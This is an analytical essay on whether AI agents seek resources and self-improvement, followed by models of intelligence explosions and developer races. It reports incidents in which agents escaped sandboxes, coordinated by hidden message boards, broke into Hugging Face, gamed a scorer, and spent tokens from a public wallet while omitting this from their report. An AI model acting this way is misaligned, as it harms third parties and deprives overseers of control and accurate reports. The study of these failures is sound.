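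The work at Anthropic is more relevant, since the models doing it are helping to build their replacements. But people order that work, and Salib's prediction is about what AIs would do if they could choose. Manheim points out that a company whose model refuses can try again until it gets one that doesn't, or can punish the refusal. The models in use may therefore be willing because developers selected willing models. A system that cares only about completing its assigned task also has no reason to refuse when that task is to improve the next model.

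Anthropic says that no AI can yet design and develop its own successor without people, who still choose most of the goals. It thinks future models might be "sufficiently wise to halt development" if they could not solve alignment, but it warns that small faults could compound as models build their successors. A plateau in AI progress would be hard to interpret, because a shortage of chips or energy could cause one even if no AI were holding back.

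The evidence counts against a stronger version of Salib's claim, that any AI able to understand the danger will refuse to contribute to it. Models have been able to explain the danger since at least GPT-4, and later models contribute anyway. To test his actual claim, researchers would need to give an agent with a long-term goal of its own a real opportunity to build a more capable successor, without instructing it either way or penalizing it for declining. If he is right, the agent should be more willing to accept extra chips than to retrain itself.

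## What AI agents have done with resources nobody told them to take

By late 2026, AI agents had taken computing power, login credentials and a little test currency without being told to. People who object that nobody needs unlimited compute assume this won't happen, but how much these cases weaken their objection depends on why the agents took the resources. An agent that takes something to finish its current task has no more use for it once the task ends. If it stores up resources for later, its motive could outlast any one task. If it spends them on making itself more capable, it has begun the process that those people rule out.

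Most of the evidence about motives comes from chains of thought, the text that models write while working through a problem. Words like "wanted" and "believed" below are shorthand for what agents wrote in their chains of thought and what they did afterward.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could break into software. One test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each, an agent has to use a specific flaw in a program to retrieve a piece of data called a flag. OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes, closed-off virtual computers meant to keep them off the internet and unable to contact one another.

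OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how both barriers failed. Agents used a shared software store as a message board, reached the internet, and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They also broke into part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is a separate account by METR, which evaluates AI systems. Two METR staff members and one from the safety organisation Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They counted about 1,200 agents on the main message board. These agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files in five days, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on a highly persistent research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and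 the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is public.

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so only a small fraction took part in the attack. But of 533 agents already on the board in the hours before it, more than 90 per cent joined.

The tasks that agents discussed on the board explain much of their behaviour. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and this 22 per cent of the test accounted for 93 per cent of the tasks discussed. Many of them may have no legitimate solution, since the test's designers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs can't be exploited through the specified flaw. An agent without a solvable task was in the position that makes even a satisficer risky, where no ordinary plan is good enough.

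Some of what the agents took was computing power. They got into a cloud sandbox that a customer had rented from the provider Modal and used it for online research and as a base for the attack. They also ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face production servers, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.

The agents' larger gain in compute probably came from one another. OpenAI gave each agent a budget for its own task, but the message board let agents pool the computing power of separate runs. One agent handed its notes to a newcomer that had the same task and far more budget left. The newcomer then coordinated hundreds of agents, sending about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. In a random sample of 30 agents, METR found nine that had received work originating with the newcomer. An agent that gets others to work on its problem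 has more compute devoted to that problem, even if OpenAI pays for no more in total.

### What the agents were after

The agents that broke into Hugging Face hardly needed to steal answers, because within hours of setting up the board they had worked out how to derive the flag for any task. They kept working for days because they had read the published paper on ExploitGym and concluded that a scorer would also check whether they had used the intended flaw. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so they could have submitted their flags and passed without the later work.

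The agents' instructions had warned that other methods would fail, so as far as they could tell, they had not finished. Their behavior looks like over-verification, but they were not trying to remove a small remaining doubt.

Near the end of its run, at least one agent planned a risky trick to get past the scorer, then dropped the plan shortly before submitting. It had put the chance that the trick would help at under 5 per cent and the risk of spoiling its own result at perhaps more than 20 per cent. A maximiser behaves this way when another check has a real downside.

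To study motives more widely, METR had AI agents read the records of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. Each of the 100 could have several motives.

| Apparent reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions or records of other runs | 89 |
| A broader interest in infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
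| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program under attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents or the group | 21 |

The main motive was the scorer for about 60 agents, solutions or records of other runs for about 30, and something else for around ten. OpenAI puts more weight on attempts to look up solutions, though it also describes how preoccupied the agents were with the scorer. The disagreement makes little difference to the question of resources, because both motives come from the assigned task.

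The 66 agents with a broader interest in infrastructure or credentials matter more. OpenAI says that some agents stopped reasoning about their own task and began to pursue access and information that might be useful to the group. The agent that first ran its own code on Hugging Face's servers noted that it had a large budget and could "help broader ecosystem". This behavior fits instrumental convergence, which predicts that agents will gather generally useful means before knowing exactly what they are for. It is also the closest the agents came to taking resources for later use, though only for use over the next few days, and the group's main project was still to fool the scorer.

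These counts are rough, and the broad order of motives is probably more reliable than the exact numbers. METR had no time to check the tags carefully, and it relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, for its analysis. METR found that this model often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about. METR also could not run the main model, and OpenAI set the dates that the investigation covered.

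The agents also helped one another in ways that are harder to explain as attempts to raise their own scores. Some persuaded agents with little budget left to run experiments that would probably ruin those agents' own results but would inform the rest. One agent with a very large remaining budget hesitated, then agreed when others pressed it, reasoning that its own prospects might be close to zero anyway.

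Salib expects copies of an AI to compete if each has a self-centred goal. Most of these agents were copies of one model, each scored individually, yet METR noticed none that tried to free-ride on the others' work. The goals they had learned were apparently less self-centred than the scoring. This weakens the hope that rivalry between copies will limit the resources they gather.

A few agents read the board and left without taking part, one of them calling the attack "clearly unethical". Many more noticed that the attack was outside their task but carried on. METR searched all the records and found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did.

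Nobody knows how long the agents would have continued. A large share of them stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, probably because an outside process killed them, and Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. Some that noticed they had lost access decided to wait for it to come back.

### OpenAI's explanation

OpenAI blames four patterns of behaviour. The agents looked for unintended ways to score well (reward hacking), persisted with tasks that seemed impossible, communicated without permission, and adopted goals from one another.

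The company traced some of this to training. During one run that contributed to the main model, agents probed forbidden parts of their environment more and more often. Axios reports that they did so particularly when their intended tools were missing or broken, and that training sometimes rewarded them for it. One agent, whose task was to recreate a program, briefly considered whether it was allowed to obtain and copy the original, then did so and earned a high reward.

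OpenAI thinks the message boards grew out of training in which agents are meant to work in teams. Isolated agents left notes for themselves in shared places, other agents found the notes, and they began using the same places to communicate. This also happened outside the software store. Fortune (2026) reports a case in which OpenAI's agents used a German wiki as a message board.

An agent could set aside its own doubts when another agent told it to proceed. One agent recognised that its task did not authorise it to run code on Hugging Face's systems, and paused. Another agent then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as permission.

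OpenAI's account of how the behaviour could have arisen is persuasive, but OpenAI trained the models, and METR did not examine the training or confirm the report's claims. The rise in probing shows only that training could have strengthened the tendency. A model that never received such rewards might have done some of the same things.

### Two cases involving cryptocurrency

A smaller incident is easier to interpret. *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) describes an internal OpenAI model that was assigned to update a cryptocurrency trading app and get it running on a test network. This required paying fees in test tokens, which have little real value. The model had no tokens and no permission to spend anyone else's.

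The model first tried to get free tokens from services for developers. When that failed, it checked 362 wallet addresses whose recovery phrases, which work like passwords, were already public. One held enough to cover the fees. The model considered whether it had permission to use the wallet, and decided this was acceptable because the phrase was public and the tokens had no cash value. It charged the fees to that wallet, completed the task and left the spending out of its final report. This happened on 26 June 2026, and OpenAI discovered it only on 25 September, while auditing old runs.

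Here the agent sought resources as an instrumental goal, and only until it had enough for its task. It paid for what the task needed and finished. This case fits well with Thorstad's reply to the power-seeking argument, that seeking some resources is very different from seeking all of them. It is less reassuring about permission, because the agent relied on its own estimate of the harm instead of the owner's consent.

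*Let It Flow* (2025) reports that ROME, an agent model from Alibaba, opened a hidden remote connection to an outside machine and diverted graphics processors from training to mine cryptocurrency. The researchers who built ROME began investigating early one morning, when a firewall flagged a burst of security violations coming from their training servers. They first suspected a faulty setting or an outside intruder. But the violations recurred at irregular intervals over several runs, and the team's logs showed that they coincided with episodes in which the agent was running code.

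No prompt had mentioned mining, and the tasks did not require it. So ROME, unlike the agent in the wallet case, can't have been simply getting what its job needed. Money is useful for almost any goal, and an agent that mined cryptocurrency to spend later would be a textbook example of instrumental convergence.

The paper doesn't establish that this is what happened. Its account of the episode includes no reasoning in which the agent planned to use the money, no later attempt to spend it, and no figure for how often mining occurred. The researchers call the events "instrumental side effects" of training, an awkward phrase because an agent pursues instrumental goals but not side effects. Perhaps the agent, while trying many actions during training, simply reproduced a kind of program that is common on the internet. Telling these possibilities apart would require the agent's own reasoning or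 a test of whether mining stops when the money becomes useless.

### What controlled tests have measured

Incidents show that agents can do something, but are poor evidence of how often they do it. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has counted 44 cases in which a leading developer's agents went against what users wanted, escaped from a test or made up results. OpenAI's public list had reached 19 cases by mid-October. Many of these cases have nothing to do with resources, and neither total comes with a count of the runs in which nothing went wrong.

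Anthropic has measured a rate for one kind of taking. It put its models in a sandbox that it had deliberately weakened, so that they could reach files and credentials outside it, and counted the scenarios in which they used them. Help Net Security (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, gives these results:

| Model | Scenarios in which it used files or credentials from outside the sandbox |
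|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

Mythos 5.2 left the outside files and credentials alone in about 97 per cent of scenarios. The rate of using them fell by a factor of more than twelve from an older model in the same line. The newer model is better at finding software flaws, so a lack of skill is unlikely to explain the drop. If greater ability inevitably led models to seek resources, the rate should have risen.

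However, Mythos 5.2 more often expressed a suspicion that it was being tested than other recent Claude models did, which Anthropic says makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict. AISI (2026), in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, found that a pre-release version considered this possibility in 96 per cent of cases in one of AISI's own tests. A model may not act on this suspicion, but when the suspicion appears in nearly every case, too few other cases remain to show whether the model would behave differently without it.

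After the July incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model compromises infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. It found that adding the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT's users get could cut the rate of compromise more than a hundredfold. OpenAI did not give the underlying rates, so it is hard to judge how much risk remains. If the rate fell from 50 per cent to 0.5 per cent, for instance, 20,000 runs would still produce about 100 cases.

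Another possible cause is that agents don't know where the limits are. OpenAI describes a test in which AISI let agents with open internet access attack a simulated network. GPT-5.6 Sol picked up a login token that another lab's agent had left in public view, and used it to look for a way into the simulation. Nobody had told the agents explicitly what they could and couldn't do online, and AISI names this as a possible cause.

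Clearer information does not always help, though. AISI also replayed a July scenario in which Claude Mythos 5 had attacked a real software project. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often. The experiment was more about harming an outsider than taking resources, but the result is evidence against the idea that such agents merely mistake real systems for part of the exercise.

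These tests cover what an agent does when something useful for its current task lies within reach, so the rates from Anthropic and OpenAI don't show how often agents stockpile resources. An experiment on stockpiling would give an agent everything its task needs, leave spare compute or credentials nearby, and record whether it takes them. The agent would also need some prospect of using them later, such as further tasks or a memory that carries over, because otherwise even an agent that perfectly maximised its goal would have no reason to take them.

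### Reasoning, habit or weak safeguards

Commentators have been quick to say that this record fits Omohundro's and Bostrom's predictions. Mowshowitz, writing on his site thezvi about other alignment problems that OpenAI had disclosed, describes "early forms of instrumental convergence" that serve the assigned task even when this means getting around restrictions. The wallet case supports him, because the agent lacked something, tried the permitted source, and then looked for another. In the Hugging Face incident, agents also wrote down what they hoped to gain from access and changed their plans when a route failed. Habit alone would not easily produce such flexible behaviour.

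Yet reasoning about their own task doesn't explain why agents wrecked their own runs to help others, or why some joined the attack without a clear idea of how it would help. Training explains this better, because an agent that has learned to cooperate, and to probe its surroundings when stuck, may do both even when it gains nothing. Both explanations can be true, since training can make a model better at finding means to an end and more inclined to reuse the particular means it used before.

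The argument that weak safeguards were to blame rests on the hundredfold drop and on OpenAI's not having switched on its monitoring for these tests. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face's systems. Such monitoring would have stopped the attack without removing the tendency behind it. The added instructions, by contrast, change what the model tries to do. If a page of instructions and some surrounding software can reduce the behaviour so sharply, getting into other people's systems was not a goal the agents pursued in every setting.

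The most likely explanation combines all of these. Training rewarded persistence and rule-breaking, hard tasks gave agents a reason for both, and OpenAI had removed much of what normally restrains them. The conduct was also probably not entirely undirected, since training had partly rewarded it even though nobody ordered it.

Future cases may be harder to interpret. Fortune reports that OpenAI's evaluations of its Astra model found a substantial decline in how much the chain of thought can reveal about possible misbehaviour. Investigators who can't read an agent's reasoning will have to infer its motives from the resources it takes, which is difficult because agents with different motives can take resources in much the same way.

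### Whether any agent tried to improve itself

None of these cases shows an agent trying, unasked, to retrain itself, alter its own program or build a more capable successor. The agents on the message board came closest to self-improvement, as a group. They wrote shared tools, saved notes that could outlive a run, and divided up the work. One reasoned, in METR's paraphrase, that generic capabilities could be useful to its peers. This made the group more capable, and METR thinks it achieved things that even a long-running single agent probably could not have. But the agents' underlying model stayed the same, and they built the tools to get past one test.

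ROME was in some ways better placed, since it had access to the processors that were training it. It diverted them to mining, which took compute away from the process that was making it more capable. There is no sign that it understood this, but a system trying to improve itself would do nearly the opposite.

The absence of such attempts is weaker evidence than it may seem. The agents in the July tests had days at most, and an improvement is worthwhile only if it saves more work than it takes. Training a better model would have taken far more work than most of their tasks, so even an agent that reasoned perfectly about means and ends would not have tried it. Copying a flag, borrowing a wallet or asking another agent for help took much less work. Self-improvement might be worthwhile for an agent with a project lasting years and access to a training system, but none of these agents was in that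 position.

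## Recursive improvement without an AI that seeks it

No agent in these incidents tried to build a better AI on its own initiative, but recursive improvement may not require an agent that does. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Drexler argues that AI could speed up AI development even if no system modified itself or aimed to become more capable. He wrote partly to challenge the common picture of superintelligence as a single agent with its own goals.

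### Research as a set of bounded tasks

People who work on AI develop training algorithms, write benchmarks, search for better network designs and design chips. None of these jobs requires a system that can do everything. Drexler's central argument is that if advances in AI gradually let machines take over any human task, they will also let machines take over AI research, which consists of human tasks too. Each task that developers automate speeds up research, including the work of automating more tasks. He expects this to increase progress per unit of human effort "without obvious bound". The field as a whole improves, as it does today, without any "self" that improves.

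Each job in the process can have a fixed budget and a deadline. Drexler uses machine translation as an example. A translation system might draw on deep knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology, but its work ends when it has produced the translated text. Designing a better translation system and designing a tool that designs translation systems are also jobs that end.

He adds that intense optimisation can make such systems safer if developers score them on the resources they use as well as their results. A racing car can't carry a busload of passengers because its designers left out everything that didn't make it faster. Similarly, if developers penalise a system for using compute, training will tend to remove any planning its task doesn't need. The penalty would also discourage the system from checking its work more than necessary.

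But a bounded task is not enough without that kind of training. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face had bounded tasks and fixed budgets, but their training had sometimes rewarded breaking the rules.

People could also stay in charge without taking part in every step. Drexler distinguishes working inside the research loop, which can slow it down, from setting its goals and monitoring it from outside. Research could therefore run at machine speed under human direction.

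### Ten finite requests

This model supports part of the objection that no one needs unlimited computing power. If Drexler is right, people can get very advanced AI without building a system with open-ended aims. But a series of limited requests could have much the same effect as unlimited improvement, which the objection rules out because nobody would ask for it.

Suppose a company asks its AI research tools to cut the cost of training a model by a fifth. The tools succeed and stop. The company then asks for another cut of a fifth, and goes on until it has made ten such requests. The cost is now

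0.8<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.107

or about 11 per cent of what it was at the start. Every request had a definite target, and no tool did anything between requests. Yet the same budget now buys more than nine times as much training, and nothing about the tenth request makes it the last.

Whether the company makes an eleventh request depends on how it uses the savings. If it trains the same model every year, at an original cost of $100 million, the first cut saves $20 million a year but the tenth saves only $2.7 million. Eventually a cut will cost more to find than it saves, and the company will stop, as the objection predicts. But if the company keeps spending $100 million a year and trains larger models instead, each cut lets it buy 25 per cent more training. It then has a reason to keep requesting cuts as long as larger models are worth having.

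In 2023, Drexler looked back at his report and saw something closer to the second pattern. Developers were under pressure to make language models smaller and cheaper, but as the models became more capable, people ran more copies of them and used more resources in total.

An economy full of bounded AI services could therefore behave as if it wanted more compute. Drexler calls such tendencies "tropisms", the biological term for movements like a plant's growth towards light. Revenue from AI services pays for more chips, and under competition, thousands of separate research projects steadily improve hardware and software. The results resemble the instrumental goals on Bostrom's list, such as gaining resources and intelligence, but no AI system needs to have those goals. The tendency would remain even if engineers removed all ambition from every AI system, because it comes from the companies that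 sell the services and the people who buy them.

An AI system may help to improve its successor even if nobody asks it to. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind report, examines how AI might advance from human level to being more capable than large organisations of people. One route is recursive improvement, which in the report includes improvement through data. If a system spends a long time producing a proof or a useful program, developers can train the next model on the result. A customer who wanted only the proof has then helped to improve that model. Genewein and colleagues think this may already be happening, although developers still have to decide to train on these results.

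### Whether people would settle for bounded services

Drexler saw little practical reason to build a general agent that rewrites itself. He thought a collection of AI services, including one that develops new services, could do the same work, and developers could test its parts separately. He still expected people to build such agents unless someone actively prevented it, because so many wanted to.

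Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that systems limited to giving people answers will lose out to systems that act. Waiting for people slows systems down. If human approval takes up half the time needed for each financial trade, even an infinitely fast trading program can only double the pace. Human involvement can also make the results worse. In chess between teams that each combined people and computers, the people originally chose most of the moves, but from about 2007 human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. Customers also usually want a result more than advice on how to get it.

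Gwern also argues that acting makes a system more intelligent. An agent can choose the examples that will teach it the most, spend longer on hard problems and try out its ideas. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo learned to predict the moves of human players, but it became superhuman only by playing against itself. Gwern adds that an agent can always choose not to act, so it should be able to match any tool and sometimes do better. This assumes that the agent has had enough experience to learn when acting doesn't help.

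These arguments show that systems that make choices are valuable, but not that such systems need open-ended goals. Gwern counts a neural network's choice of which part of an image to examine more closely as an action, and a system can make that choice without any aim beyond its current task. Drexler's services also include agents with bounded tasks. But the argument from speed does give owners a reason to delegate longer and broader jobs, because stopping to ask a human for instructions takes time, and a job such as "run our research programme" may have no clear end.

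One reply to Gwern is that although people will build agents, most of the intelligence will come from large models trained to predict fixed data. Recent practice favours Gwern's view. Genewein and colleagues report that later stages of training, often made up of artificial tasks in which a model learns by trial and error, have begun to use at least as much compute as the initial training on text.

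Advice from a tool could also lead its owner to turn it into an agent. *Tools want to become agents* makes this argument, inspired by a similar one about satisficers in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*. Suppose an owner asks a tool for the best plan within their means. Those means include the tool itself, which may be their most effective resource, so the best plan may be to improve it and let it act. The owner could refuse, but would then be rejecting the plan they asked for. Many owners won't need persuading. AI companies are trying to build agents because their users want them, according to *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

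Drexler revised some of his views because of language models. In 2023 he still thought his general model fitted the facts well, and he knew of no persuasive argument that a single powerful agent would be more valuable than a group of task-focused ones. But he had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, whereas a single language model could translate, write code and answer medical questions. This weakened his earlier claim that a general agent would be more complicated to build. He now thought general agents might be easier to develop than he had supposed, and that people would probably do so. He also noted that a language model can play an agent with a small task or one that plans to conquer the world, depending on the prompt. A model that provides a bounded service in one product could therefore pursue a sweeping goal in another.

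### When each gain speeds up the next

People may pursue recursive improvement, with or without AI agents, and still get less from each attempt. Every advance makes AI researchers more productive, but it also uses up an idea that was relatively easy to find. The process speeds up only if productivity rises by more than the difficulty of finding the next idea.

Suppose AI systems do all of the company's research, and each cut also makes them a fifth cheaper to run. The company can then run 25 per cent more of them on the same budget. If they get 25 per cent more done, a cut that needs the same amount of work as the last will take only four-fifths as long. But each cut may need more work than the one before. If the first takes 30 days, the results are as follows:

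| Extra work each cut needs, compared with the last | Days for the tenth cut | Days for all ten cuts |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.5 | 180 |
| 25% | 30 | 300 |
| 40% | 83 | 526 |

When each cut needs 10 per cent more work than the one before, the cuts come faster and faster. At 25 per cent, the pace is steady. At 40 per cent, each cut takes 12 per cent longer than the last, so the pace slows but never reaches zero.

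*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, sets out a general version of this condition that economists have used. Let *A* be the efficiency of the AI systems, and suppose the amount of compute stays the same. The rate at which *A* increases is then proportional to

*A*<sup>1 + λ − β</sup>

The number λ measures how much additional researchers help. It is 1 if doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress, and lower if they get in one another's way. The number β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Growth is faster than exponential if λ is greater than β. In the table, λ is 1 in every row, and β is about 0.43 in the top row, 1 in the middle row and 1.5 in the bottom row.

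Taken literally, the top row would allow infinitely many cuts within 250 days. The essay shows that such growth requires the time for each round of improvement to shrink rapidly towards zero. If each new version needed a five-day test that nobody could shorten, cuts could come at most once every five days, however productive the researchers became. Improvement would continue under such a limit, but it would stop accelerating.

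The equation also leaves out any increase in the AI researchers' intelligence. It describes them only as becoming cheaper to run, and therefore more numerous. The essay treats the equation as something like a lower bound, since developers could also work on intelligence.

### Doubts about the returns

Thorstad thinks ideas will get harder to find too quickly for an intelligence explosion to happen. He compares research to fishing in a pond without putting anything back, so that the easiest fish to catch go first. In the 1950s, every billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty drugs that American regulators approved, but by the 2000s it produced less than one. He also warns against projecting rapid growth far into the future, citing a 1960 model that predicted an infinite human population by 2026.

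Replacing human researchers with AI would not replenish the supply of easy discoveries. Thorstad accepts that AI systems would be better at mastering a large body of knowledge, but he argues that the main difficulty lies in the problems, whoever works on them. Bottlenecks could also limit progress. If developers can speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but can't speed up the rest, the whole process can become at most ten times faster.

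His argument is strongest against growth that continues over many orders of magnitude. He allows that falling research productivity may not seriously hinder work that goes only a "hop, skip or a jump" beyond present knowledge. This makes the argument less reassuring, because some of the dangers people fear from AI might require only a modest advance.

Genewein and colleagues reply that the supply of AI researchers could grow faster than the difficulty of the research. They point to Moore's law, where chipmakers offset the eighteenfold fall in productivity by employing more researchers. They also estimate that effective compute, which combines the number of chips with how efficiently software uses them, grows about tenfold each year. At that rate, a developer could run 18 times as many AI researchers after little more than a year. They conclude that harder research may be only a minor obstacle.

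This estimate is probably too optimistic. The tenfold figure combines yearly growth of 1.5 times from better hardware, 2.5 times from higher spending and 3 times from better algorithms. Higher spending doesn't make researchers cheaper, as Genewein and colleagues acknowledge, and better algorithms are part of what the research is supposed to produce. With hardware improvements alone, reaching a factor of 18 would take about seven years. That is still much less time than the chip industry took to expand its research workforce by the same factor.

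Adding researchers wouldn't remove every obstacle. Experiments take time, and the report points out that chip factories can't run at the speed of software. Developers also need to tell reliably whether a new system is better than the last, which becomes difficult once the systems outperform the people judging them. Genewein and colleagues think recursive improvement might fizzle out for this reason, or need rapidly increasing resources to continue. They leave open how serious these obstacles will be.

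In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert accepts that AI models are becoming central to AI development, but predicts considerable losses in the process, with progress looking more like a straight line than an exponential curve. He argues that AI agents are good at improving a single score, whereas the best researchers make many ideas work together, and that a better score does not always make a model more useful. He also expects limited compute to continue to slow progress, because company leaders have to decide which projects get it.

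Lambert's most testable claim is that adding more agents soon stops helping. A researcher may gain a lot from three or four agents, but few people could find useful work for 300 every day, and similar models tend to come up with similar ideas. He thought it would be nearly impossible to direct 10,000 agents at one problem, but OpenAI did roughly that to solve the Navier–Stokes problem. This is evidence against the strong form of his claim, but mathematics is a favourable case because a computer can check a proof. It is harder to check whether a new training method will make a model more useful. The run also did not show how much worse 1,000 agents would have done.

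If Thorstad and Lambert are right, recursive improvement will fall short of the explosion some people expect, but those people may still pursue it. Chipmakers kept funding the research behind Moore's law as its productivity fell, because better chips were worth the growing expense. Falling returns would stop people from requesting further improvements only once the next one cost more than anyone would pay.

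## Why developers direct AI towards building better AI

Developers now publicly give orders that roughly amount to telling AI to keep improving AI. This counts against the objection that nobody needs unlimited computing power, which assumes that further improvements stop being worth paying for once people have what they wanted. In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was plausible that the company would have an "intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*, he called these goals the core thrust of OpenAI's research programme.

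Both targets have deadlines, and neither requires indefinite improvement. Whether OpenAI will be satisfied when it reaches them depends on why it wants them.

### Why demand for compute keeps growing

Users tend to find more tasks for AI when compute gets cheaper, so the amount of compute they need isn't fixed. Suppose an AI system charges $100 to check a contract, and a law firm has it check the 50 most important ones each year, for $5,000. If the price falls to $1, the firm might check all 10,000 of its contracts. Its bill would only double, but it would use 200 times as much compute. A firm with 2,000 contracts would pay less than before and still use 40 times as much.

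Some work is worth doing only if AI can do it quickly. Anthropic reports that in April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years, so without AI the errors would probably have remained.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an account of how AI is changing the company's own work, describes a case in which researchers who lost one use for compute found others almost at once. On 7 August 2026, after early signs that its Astra model might have dangerous hacking abilities, OpenAI restricted work on Astra to more secure systems. Over the next week, the compute used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2 per cent. Other models' share of the same kind of work rose by 17.2 per cent, which made up for about 85 per cent of the drop and implies that total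 use fell by only about 2 per cent. This was a single week, however, and a company that has already paid for its chips has every reason to keep them busy.

Chip sales are a wider measure. On 17 November 2026, the chipmaker Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, about double that of a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). Data centres accounted for about 93 per cent of it. Revenue is an imperfect guide to how much computing customers get, since more than half of it was Nvidia's profit. Customers also use many of the chips to answer users' questions rather than to help build new models.

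Sales can't keep doubling every year for long. Four quarters at this level would total about $460 billion, and after eight more doublings, annual sales would roughly equal what the world now produces in a year. But buyers do not seem to be near that limit.

Developers also want compute because their rivals have it. Suppose two companies each want 10 per cent more compute than the other. No finite amounts can satisfy both. If one has 100 units, the other wants 110, so the first wants 121, and after 25 such steps the figure has grown more than tenfold. Each order is for a finite amount. The process ends when one company runs out of money or stops trying to lead.

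In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), recalls something similar. Around 2017, OpenAI became convinced that more compute reliably produced better AI, and it sought much more than it had planned to use, believing this was the only way to be at the frontier of research. He now gives the same reason for focusing on recursive self-improvement, calling it "the only way to remain at the frontier of AI research". A company has to keep improving its AI to stay at the frontier, because the frontier moves whenever a rival advances.

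Pachocki believes OpenAI could make its models better at mathematical research, but the company does not prioritise this because it considers self-improvement and automated alignment research more urgent.

### A race between two developers

Rivalry can lead developers to push on even if all of them would prefer that everyone held back. Suppose two developers each decide whether to push on with automating AI research, and score the possible outcomes as follows:

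| | Second developer holds back | Second developer pushes on |
|---|---|---|
| First developer holds back | 3 each | First gets 1, second gets 4 |
| First developer pushes on | First gets 4, second gets 1 | 2 each |

If the second developer holds back, the first gets 4 points by pushing on and 3 by holding back. If the second pushes on, the first gets 2 by pushing on and 1 by holding back. Either way, the first does better by pushing on, and the same is true for the second. Both therefore push on and get 2, although both would have got 3 by holding back. This is the prisoner's dilemma that Conitzer described, and each developer would push on even if its only use for the improved AI were to avoid falling behind.

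Now suppose that pushing on is dangerous enough to cut the lone developer's 4 to 2.5. If the other developer holds back, holding back is now the better choice, since 3 is more than 2.5. The game is now like Conitzer's stag hunt: mutual restraint is stable, but so is mutual pushing, since 2 is still more than 1. Let *p* be the chance that the rival holds back. Holding back is better on average if

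3*p* + 1(1 − *p*) > 2.5*p* + 2(1 − *p*)

which is true when *p* is more than 2/3. Each developer therefore has to be at least fairly confident in the other.

A danger to everyone does not necessarily do more to discourage pushing on, even though it also threatens the developer that holds back. Suppose the danger takes 1.5 points from both developers whenever either of them pushes on, and a second one pushing on adds no further danger. A developer that pushes on alone still gets 2.5, the one that holds back gets −0.5, and if both push on, each gets 0.5. The required confidence is still two-thirds, because once one developer pushes on, the danger exists whatever the other does. A company can therefore sincerely believe that the technology is dangerous and still have a reason to build it.

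Restraint is harder to sustain with more rivals. Suppose a single rival that continues does as much harm as in the two-developer case, and each rival independently has a 90 per cent chance of holding back. The chance that all of them hold back is 73 per cent with three rivals. With four, it falls to just under 66 per cent, which is too low to sustain restraint.

*Racing to the precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, is the best-known formal model of how careful developers would be in a race to build the first very powerful AI. In the model, each of several teams has some level of ability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest ability *minus* safety wins, since precautions slow a team down, and the probability that its AI is safe equals its safety level. A team scores 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e*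 if another team wins safely, where *e* is the team's enmity, or how much it minds losing.

Suppose there are two teams that know each other's abilities, and one leads by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level *s*, the other team can overtake it only by choosing a level below *s* − Δ, so it can expect a score of at most about *s* − Δ from doing so. If it lets the leader win, it can expect *s*(1 − *e*). It will accept defeat as long as

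*s*(1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − Δ, or *s* ≤ Δ/*e*

The leader therefore chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, its lead divided by enmity, capped at 1. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, which means that losing is as bad as a disaster, it chooses 0.2 and accepts an 80 per cent risk of disaster. With the same lead, the risk falls to 60 per cent if enmity is 0.5 and to zero if enmity is 0.2 or less.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also find that adding teams can increase the danger. More surprisingly, the danger can also increase when teams know more about one another's abilities, because teams that know the race is close have a reason to cut precautions. Checking whether rivals have stopped provides a different kind of information, so this finding isn't an argument against it.

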